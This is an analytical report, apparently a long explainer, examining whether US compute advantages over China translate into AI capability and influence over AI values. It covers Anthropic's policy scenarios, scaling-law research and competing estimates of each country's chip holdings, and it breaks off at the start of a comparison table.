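# Compute in US–China AI competition: whether a shortage of chips would change whose values shape AI

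## The argument that chips decide whose values shape AI

Companies need large numbers of specialised chips to build advanced AI models, and more to run them for users. American firms design most of the best chips and rely on manufacturers and toolmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. For several years, the US government has limited what these companies may sell to China. Some American companies and officials argue that the side with the most chips will build the best AI, and that the side with the best AI will decide whose values and priorities the technology serves.

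The conclusion had supporters before anyone set out the full argument for it. In July 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called in the Washington Post for a "democratic AI" to prevail over an "authoritarian AI", as Fortune (2024) reported. The Trump administration later made a similar claim on the website of its *AI Action Plan*, writing that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards".

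### The terms

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also counts software and data centres as compute, but the US–China dispute is mostly about chips.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Inside Privacy notes in a summary of the safety report that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

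FLOP count work done. To count the capacity to do it, and to add up unlike chips, analysts use the H100-equivalent, after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. The research group behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it like this:

capacity in H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the whole world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. This conversion uses peak ratings, which measure the most a chip can do, and two chips with the same rating can do quite different amounts of useful work.

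Developers use compute to train models on data and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer short of compute therefore has to choose between a weaker next model and worse service for its existing customers.

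The frontier is the most capable models at a given date. Some developers keep their models closed and sell access to them. Others publish open weights, a model's learned parameters, which anyone can download, run and alter.

### Five links

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Compute sets capability: more chips make for more capable models.
2. The United States holds far more compute than China. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's total and all Chinese companies together just over 5%, leaving out smuggled chips and rented ones, by the count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).
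3. So American developers lead, and can stay ahead.
4. The lead brings military strength, users around the world and a say over international rules.
5. That influence carries the leader's values with it.

Counting the chips can establish who holds them. The other steps in the argument are claims about cause and effect in machine learning, business, military organisation and diplomacy. These subjects are so different that someone who knows a great deal about one may be guessing about another.

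### Anthropic's two scenarios

The fullest statement of the whole chain of argument is *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, a policy paper that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published on 14 May 2026.

Anthropic claims that most gains in AI performance have historically come from using more compute. In its view, talent, data and better algorithms also matter but cannot make up for too few chips. It argues that a lead in compute grows into a lead in algorithms, because finding better algorithms takes experiments and experiments take chips. This is its reply to the objection that scarcity might push Chinese engineers to find methods that need less compute. Anthropic expects the feedback between compute and algorithms to strengthen as AI models do more of the research themselves.

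But Chinese models are already close to American ones. Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months", which is not much for a country with such an advantage in hardware. It attributes the small gap to two workarounds. First, Chinese developers smuggle in American chips or use them remotely in foreign data centres, which is possible because US export controls cover chip sales but not remote access. Second, they practise distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic accuses them of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it. Anthropic thinks the United States might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it shut both routes, but shows no calculation for that figure. The estimate also depends heavily on the workarounds being the main reason the gap is small, because China would still have its talent and methods after any crackdown.

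In the first scenario, a well-funded crackdown targets chip smugglers and those who rent chips offshore. Chinese chipmakers remain years behind, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap still growing. A capability that an American company releases in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese firms find customers only in a small group of autocracies. This lead gives democracies time to write the rules for AI and gives the United States leverage to bring Beijing into agreements on AI governance. Allies join the stronger side, which strengthens it further.

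In the second scenario, the US government leaves open the routes by which China gets access to American chips, or loosens the export controls. Chinese models stay a few months behind. The Chinese government quickly puts them to use in industry and the armed forces, and its hackers keep pace with American defences. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer countries to host second-tier models that are cheap and good enough. They fill these data centres with older Chinese chips, which China can spare because its home market runs partly on American ones.

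The paper's introduction describes this second world as one where Chinese firms catch up with the frontier and even overtake America. In the scenario itself, they remain a few months behind, roughly as they were when Anthropic was writing, and gain influence through low prices and fast adoption. So by Anthropic's account, a country can trail in capability and still gain much of what the argument says a lead would provide. The two futures differ in the size of the American lead and in how well each side uses what it has.

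Anthropic allows for this by dividing the competition into four "fronts": intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability through the economic upheaval that AI may cause). It ranks intelligence first, as the main driver of adoption and distribution, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by spreading them faster. It says little about resilience. It also dislikes the word "race" because it sees no point at which one side will have won for good.

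The main example offered to show that a lead in AI brings power is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and with its help the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects governments to deploy new military capabilities "in weeks, not years".

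It asks for three things from Washington:

- tighter controls on chips, on remote access to them and on chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement
- action against distillation, including a law that makes plain it is illegal and easier sharing of information between American developers
- continued government help in exporting American AI

### What Anthropic stands to gain

The paper appeared while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out. Eighteen days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted draft paperwork for an initial public offering.

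The full filing followed in October. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic told investors that distillation could let competitors launch products at lower cost, according to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*. Curbs on distillation would thus protect Anthropic's prices, and promotion of American AI abroad would widen its market. Chip controls would hold back some of its cheapest rivals and might leave more chips for Anthropic, a very large buyer.

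Anthropic asks for strong export controls, but such controls can also work against its interests. Zhou reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's own models, and the company suspended all customer access to them until the department lifted the order.

Other versions of the argument also tend to serve the interests of the firms that make them. Altman wants export controls and an active effort to sell American AI to friendly states, and The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* notes that those states are also OpenAI's potential customers. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach found that participants dismissed rival forms of regulation as anything from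 infeasible to anti-American. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the strong form of the race story is almost entirely Western, that many of its promoters profit from it, and that the actual race is between American companies.

American developers can be right about their Chinese competitors despite having a stake in the matter, but where they are the only source of evidence, it is sensible to look for a second one.

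### Three things people mean by "values"

A country could shape the rules for AI without shaping the values or norms, although Anthropic groups all three together when it writes of a contest to shape "the values, rules, and norms of an AI-enabled future".

"Values" can mean a model's expressed values: the attitudes it shows in its answers, the facts it leaves out and the requests it refuses. A user in Nairobi or Jakarta encounters these directly, regardless of what any government intended.

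State priorities are the aims a government presses on its AI developers. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must master high-end chips and basic software and prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The American government's plan calls for frontier AI that protects free speech and American values, ExecutiveGov reports, and Trump signed an order in July 2025 requiring "ideological neutrality" in the models that federal agencies buy. Neither government's priorities describe what its population values, and a company may resist them or fail to train them into a model.

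The argument also covers the rules that other countries adopt, in law or as technical standards. *America's AI Action Plan* sets the goal of spreading American systems, hardware and standards worldwide. China objects to that kind of ambition. In the UN Security Council, its ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records.

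The link between compute and influence looks least automatic in rule-making. None of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute is European, yet the EU's training threshold is in force and the American one no longer is. Bengio and colleagues report that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed the EU's Code of Practice for AI. The code is non-binding, so this is modest evidence, but it shows American developers accepting terms that someone else wrote. Europe probably had this influence because it could offer access to a large market.

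### Two kinds of shortage

Anthropic's paper is almost entirely about a chip shortage that the United States imposes on China. A shortage can also affect the United States, or everyone at once, and the argument is different in those cases.

Take the ownership shares as round numbers, 70 for the big American companies and 5 for the Chinese, a ratio of 14 to 1. Halving the Chinese figure raises the ratio to 28 to 1. Halving both leaves it at 14 to 1: nobody gains on anybody, though both sides have less to build with. Halving only the American figure brings it down to 7 to 1. (In practice a cut in supply stops new chips from arriving and leaves the installed ones running, so the effect would build up gradually.)

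A wider shortage would most likely start in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures advanced chips for American designers. Zhou reports that Anthropic, in its share filing, warns that conflict or a blockade in the Taiwan Strait could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. American developers would suffer badly, but Chinese developers might suffer less because, according to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on rated performance. How much less depends on whether Huawei can keep making chips without foreign parts and tools.

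### Each link can fail on its own

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so someone can find every step likely and still have reason to doubt the conclusion.

More compute may not produce the better model if a rival finds a method that needs less of it or distils the leading model. A Taiwan crisis or a change of policy in Washington could shrink American holdings relative to China's. Large national holdings also do not guarantee a lead, because many of the chips may be used for other work. Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of the roughly 20 million in the world. Google and Meta use a good part of their chips to recommend content and place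 advertisements.

Whether a lead turns into power depends on how fast armies and businesses absorb new models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes Anthropic's timescale of "weeks" in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies with similarly general uses, and they spread slowly; electricity took decades to change armed forces. He grants that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as showing that its business plan relies on AI that improves AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether faster progress in the laboratory also means faster change outside it.

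Technology may also spread without the values built into it. Ding points out that the American AI company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a version of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that had been trained further to remove Chinese state censorship. Subscribers could therefore use the model's capabilities without that censorship.

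## How computing power becomes AI capability

AI developers need chips to train the models they release, to run those models for users, and to experiment with new methods. A developer with too few chips for experiments will be slower to find better methods.

### Where the chips go

The quoted cost of a model usually covers only the final training run, which takes a small part of a developer's research budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) studied OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models, converted it to dollars at plausible rental prices, and divided the result by the company's total spending on research compute.

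| Developer | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money paid for things like trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and models that were never released. The shares are rough. MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, and Denain and Wu could only place the training cost of the main Hailuo model between $5 million and $51 million. Chips also stand idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

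If most of the money goes on finding out what works, followers who can learn this from the leader's papers or products can avoid much of that spending. They should therefore be spending a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Anthropic also spends more on compute for research than for serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports compute costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, less than a third of which went to serving customers. Epoch AI's figures put that share at about 40% in 2025, though the two sources may define it differently.

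The compute used for inference also affects the quality of a model's answers. "Reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they reply, which takes more compute per question. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that reasoning improved early models' results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times the training compute would have. A developer short of chips might therefore have to give its users a weaker version of a model it has already trained.

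Peak chip ratings are a poor measure of the capacity to run AI agents. That capacity grew 4.6-fold worldwide in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### From chips to a trained model

The size of a training run depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and on its training tokens, the word fragments it learns from. Researchers use a simple rule:

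training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023 with 70 billion parameters and about 2 trillion training tokens, comes to around 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Leading American developers seldom publish the sizes of their current models, so take round numbers for a large one, a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

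6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that Denain and Wu assume for most training. Real runs might achieve a quarter of that, which is in the middle of their range. At that rate, the run needs about 135 million chip-hours, which would cost $270 million at $2 per chip-hour. A developer with 100,000 of these chips would finish in eight weeks, while one with 10,000 would need a year and a half. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so by the time the smaller developer finished, its rivals would be training models with about ten times as much compute.

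(Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token. The rule then counts only the active ones, so a trillion-parameter model of this kind can cost far less to train.)

### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

Researchers measure the effect of extra compute by a model's loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts the next token in text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and researchers call the formula for this curve a scaling law. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that the curve is regular enough for developers to estimate how much better a model will be before they commit to an expensive training run.

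Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version, where C is training compute in FLOP:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 ÷ C^0.155

The 1.7 stands for the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of training removes. The other term shrinks as compute grows, but ever more slowly:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Improvement on the row above |
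|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1.99 | |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 0.09 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.84 | 0.06 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.04 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.77 | 0.03 |

Each row represents ten times as much compute as the one before and brings about 30% less improvement. Halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes almost 90 times the compute. Developers have kept increasing compute because each operation has become cheaper and more productive, and *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that progress will last only as long as these gains keep compounding.

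A small fall in loss can still make a model much more useful. For example, a model that predicts text slightly better may have learned to do arithmetic. To see how compute affects the abilities users care about, researchers have to compare compute with scores on tests of those abilities.

### How much of the progress came from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and used a regression to split the differences in score into four parts:

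- the model's training compute
- shared progress, meaning whatever helped all developers over time
- the developer's own "secret sauce", such as better data or engineering
- everything particular to the individual model

Researchers found that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

The regression also converts every other advantage into an equivalent amount of compute. Shared progress over the period was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while actual training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the sample, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. The paper estimates that the extra compute alone would account for more than the whole rise in score, from 30% to 85%, but GPT-4.5 did worse than its size would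 predict, which cancelled some of the benefit. Overall, the paper attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

The 5,000-fold figure is unreliable. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and Mertens and colleagues took model sizes and token counts for large closed models from a website that estimates them. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. If GPT-4.5 took no more compute than Grok 4, frontier compute grew at most about 630-fold. An overestimate would also help explain why GPT-4.5 looks so inefficient. But 630 is still far more than 7.5, and compute remained the main driver when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimated models.

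The study's sample leaves out reasoning models because nobody had good data on how much compute they use while answering. In a check that added ten of them, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

Developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in how much performance they get from each FLOP. Microsoft got about 60 times as much as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much, which is too small a difference to distinguish statistically from no advantage. Part of Microsoft's advantage may come from compute that wasn't counted. Its Phi models learned from synthetic data, and Epoch AI points out that researchers usually count only the compute for the small model, not for the larger model that produced its training data. Distillation has the same effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's performance with 3%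 of the training compute.

Technique mattered most below the frontier. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% (after correcting for lucky guesses) fell 50-fold over the period. When smaller developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. So a country with few chips can reproduce older capabilities but will find it hard to match the newest ones. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant in AI without superior access to compute. However, their data come from a time when leading developers had ever more chips, so they can't show what the same engineers would have done with fewer.

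### Whether algorithms can replace compute

Analysts use effective compute to compare the contributions of chips and methods. It is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the FLOP, a developer with 1,000 chips can do what used to take 3,000.

Epoch AI's best guess is that such gains cut the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute would be one year behind at the tenfold rate and more than three years behind at the twofold rate. Both calculations assume that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one.

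Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models, removed or swapped modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most components gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency. Together, the components made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of language model developers used before 2017. Earlier research had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, so the experiments left most of it unexplained.

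Training models of several sizes revealed much of the missing gain. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold advantage.

Correcting a formula from 2020 also helped larger models more. Developers who followed the formula had put too much of any extra compute into parameters and too little into data. This error grew with model size, and correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. Including smaller improvements, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the corrected formula account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply.

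If they are right, better algorithms have mostly helped developers who already had a lot of compute. A developer with a very small budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only about 20-fold over the same period. A country short of chips would then have less compute and also gain less from each new method.

That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the study, objected that it extrapolated results from tiny models across five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are sensitive to the exact slope they measured for LSTMs. They also ran no experiments on training data or post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text.

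Better data may matter more than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Developers can filter data well without owning the most chips, which could help a country that is short of them. But Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also think that many design improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

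### Inventing a method and benefiting from it

Developing a new method can take little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and worked out from the original papers how much compute the inventors had used. Eight H100s would have been enough hardware to develop about half of them. A quarter needed almost no FLOP because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, although testing some of these took many chips at once. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

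However, the papers leave out most failed experiments, and often the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. Barnett acknowledges this, and Denain and Wu's figures suggest that the unreported work uses a lot of compute. OpenAI alone spent around $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. Barnett also had to leave out any methods that closed developers have invented but not published.

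The compute used to develop a typical new method has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median method in 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Chinese companies together own roughly a million H100-equivalents, so they would still have enough for many such projects.

Barnett's results conflict less with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they first seem to. The inventors of the Transformer used one machine with eight chips that were older and much slower than H100s. A poorly funded laboratory could have done the same work, but the developers who later trained the largest Transformers gained far more from the invention. Small experiments can also mislead. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory without enough chips for a large test may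 therefore misjudge which ideas to pursue.

A shortage of chips could change which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large budgets because budgets kept growing. Under a lasting shortage, they might develop methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett also thinks this is plausible, and the efficiency methods of Chinese laboratories may be an example. Leading developers have not yet had to work through a long shortage, so the historical record can't show whether this would happen.

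### Why a large budget's advantage may shrink

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the diminishing returns in the scaling law will make compute matter less in the long run. Thompson also co-wrote the "Secret Sauce" and "Origin" papers, so much of the evidence on both sides comes from one research group at MIT.

They imagine two developers who each begin with $1,000 of compute. The small one spends $1,000 on every new model forever, and the large one raises its spending 3.6-fold each year. Both get the same improvements in hardware (1.4-fold a year) and algorithms (2.8-fold a year). Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. Putting this into the scaling law gives:

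gap in loss after t years = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

Both terms in the brackets start at one and fall towards zero. The large developer's term falls faster, so a gap opens at first. The gap later narrows because the large developer has almost nothing left to gain while the small one is still improving. With these numbers, the gap peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years and shrinks to 0.09 after ten, when the large developer is spending more than $300 million on a model and the small one is still spending $1,000.

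The result depends on several assumptions, some of which fit the US–China case poorly. The small developer must be able to buy better chips as they appear, which export controls try to prevent. It must also get the full benefit of new algorithms. The "Origin" paper gives reason to doubt that it does, and the "Secret Sauce" paper finds that part of the gain stays inside particular companies. But Chinese developers are far richer than the model's small developer and can increase their spending, which should help them keep up.

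The model also measures performance by how well an AI system predicts a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether the model applies to systems that learn by trial and error or from their own synthetic data, since these can go beyond imitating people. They add that a slight advantage may decide who wins in direct contests.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best models in a fixed low price range quickly came closer to the best models overall, but when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap looked constant or even growing.

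### What the 2026 follow-up changes

In July 2026, all three and two colleagues narrowed the claim considerably. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability.

When a measure of capability has a ceiling, as a test score does at 100%, a slower developer who keeps improving will eventually draw close to the leader. Without a ceiling, the gap between them closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). Several measures that people care about, including the length of task a model can complete, grow faster than that.

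Two models can look close or far apart depending on the measure. Suppose one makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the other on 0.5%, and any mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task they succeed about 90% and 95% of the time, a gap of five percentage points. But the first can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, while the second can complete one of about 138. If both models halve their error rates, the gap on the ten-step task shrinks to about two percentage points, while the gap in task length doubles.

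Fogelson and colleagues apply this to export controls. When a capability has a meaningful ceiling, the controls only delay the restricted country, provided its hardware and algorithms keep improving at a steady rate. Their example is a model that helps someone reproduce a software vulnerability. Once it can do so reliably, further improvement may add little to the harm. When more capability is always useful, the controls can sustain a lasting gap. Their framework does not cover winner-take-all contests, but they expect the side with more compute to keep an advantage in them even if the gap in underlying ability becomes tiny.

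These results concern the long run but don't establish how long that is. A gap that must eventually close can still widen first, and may stay wide for years.

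## How much computing power each country has

Estimates of the American advantage over China in compute range from about twofold to fourteenfold. Researchers can't count the chips directly, so they work from sales figures, company accounts, customs records and satellite images, all of which have gaps. But much of the spread arises because researchers count different things: the chips a country's companies own, the chips inside its borders, or all the chips its companies can use.

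### Following the sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which make up the large majority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates how many chips these companies have delivered, mostly from their revenue, and divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports of big orders. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges and reports the median. For Google's own TPU chips, the median at the end of 2025 was almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million.

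This method produced the ownership shares given earlier for the end of 2025, which were over 70% for five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and just over 5% for all Chinese companies. The five had 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the Chinese share has shrunk. Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost five times the Chinese total.

The ratio of fourteen to one compares five American companies with all of China. About a quarter of the world's compute belongs to neither group, and other American companies, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, own some of that. Counting every American owner would raise the ratio.

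But the method misses some Chinese compute. Smuggled chips count toward the world total, because Nvidia sold them, but not toward China's share. Epoch AI also leaves out China's smaller chip designers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists nine, including the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu, with combined sales of about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Including them would raise China's share by about one percentage point.

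Sales figures also include chips that are not yet in use. A seller records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips can take weeks or months more to start running in a data centre.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents probably understates China's capacity for inference, which means running finished models. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, with slow arithmetic to satisfy US rules but fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at inference. The conversion may overstate what China's own chips can do, since ChinaTalk is unsure that they reach their rated speeds in practice.

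### Satellite images and customs records

AI data centres need a lot of cooling equipment, and much of it is visible from above. Researchers use satellite images of this equipment to estimate how much power a site can use, and then how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this method and company statements to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

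Epoch AI's records of large data centres include only the sites researchers have found, which account for a minority of the world's AI compute. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI data on clusters (large groups of connected chips), treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's infrastructure is scarce. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters. Comparing only the known sites would therefore tend to exaggerate the American lead.

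In a newer estimate from October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production figures to track where chips end up. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Customs records depend on accurate declarations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the mismatch is consistent with smuggling. Comparing the two countries' records would not reveal shipments that neither country recorded.

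### Owned, located or available

ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. Its estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Grouping its components in three steps shows how much the definition matters:

| What counts as Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | Share of a world total of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
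| Chips bought legally or made in China | 1.4 million | 7% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| The same plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 14% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's ownership figure, and most of the difference comes from the smaller Chinese designers. The second row, which covers everything inside China, is close to the customs figure. So Epoch AI's 5% and 10% mostly measure different things. However, ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if the counts were independent.

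The amounts of smuggled and rented compute are the least certain. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips is somewhat higher, while *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) measures them by electricity use, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk estimates rented compute at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked out how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and independently arrived at nearly the same total of 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude, so the close match is probably partly luck.

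The other check is a Chinese government speech that a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk. The speech reportedly put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second) at 16-bit precision and two at 8-bit. The official figure would equal about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, which is near the estimate for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

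ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. The same reader disagreed and suggested that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about distance, because most of the data traffic in a training run is between chips at the same site, wherever the engineers are.

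Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In one of its two scenarios, the ratio peaks at seven to one in 2027. In the other, it starts at six to one and doubles that year because export controls are strictly enforced. These ratios come from scenarios rather than a count of today's chips, but they are fairly close to what the other sources imply. If 72% of a world total of 20 million is in the United States and Chinese firms can use 2.8 million, the ratio is about five to one.

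Rhodium's comparison counts chips located in the United States, but for China it counts the chips that Chinese companies have access to, wherever they are. A chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents would therefore count for both countries, while a chip in an American company's data centre in Europe would count for neither unless a Chinese company rents it.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national advantage at nine to one. The lowest estimate, about 2.2 to one, comes from Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. This article in the Chinese state-run Global Times quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gives the United States 46% of "global computing capacity" and China 21%. Wu may be counting ordinary servers, because 21% of the world's AI chips would be more than 4 million H100-equivalents,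 far more than ChinaTalk's estimate for China even with smuggled and rented chips included.

| Source | American compute | Chinese compute | Ratio |
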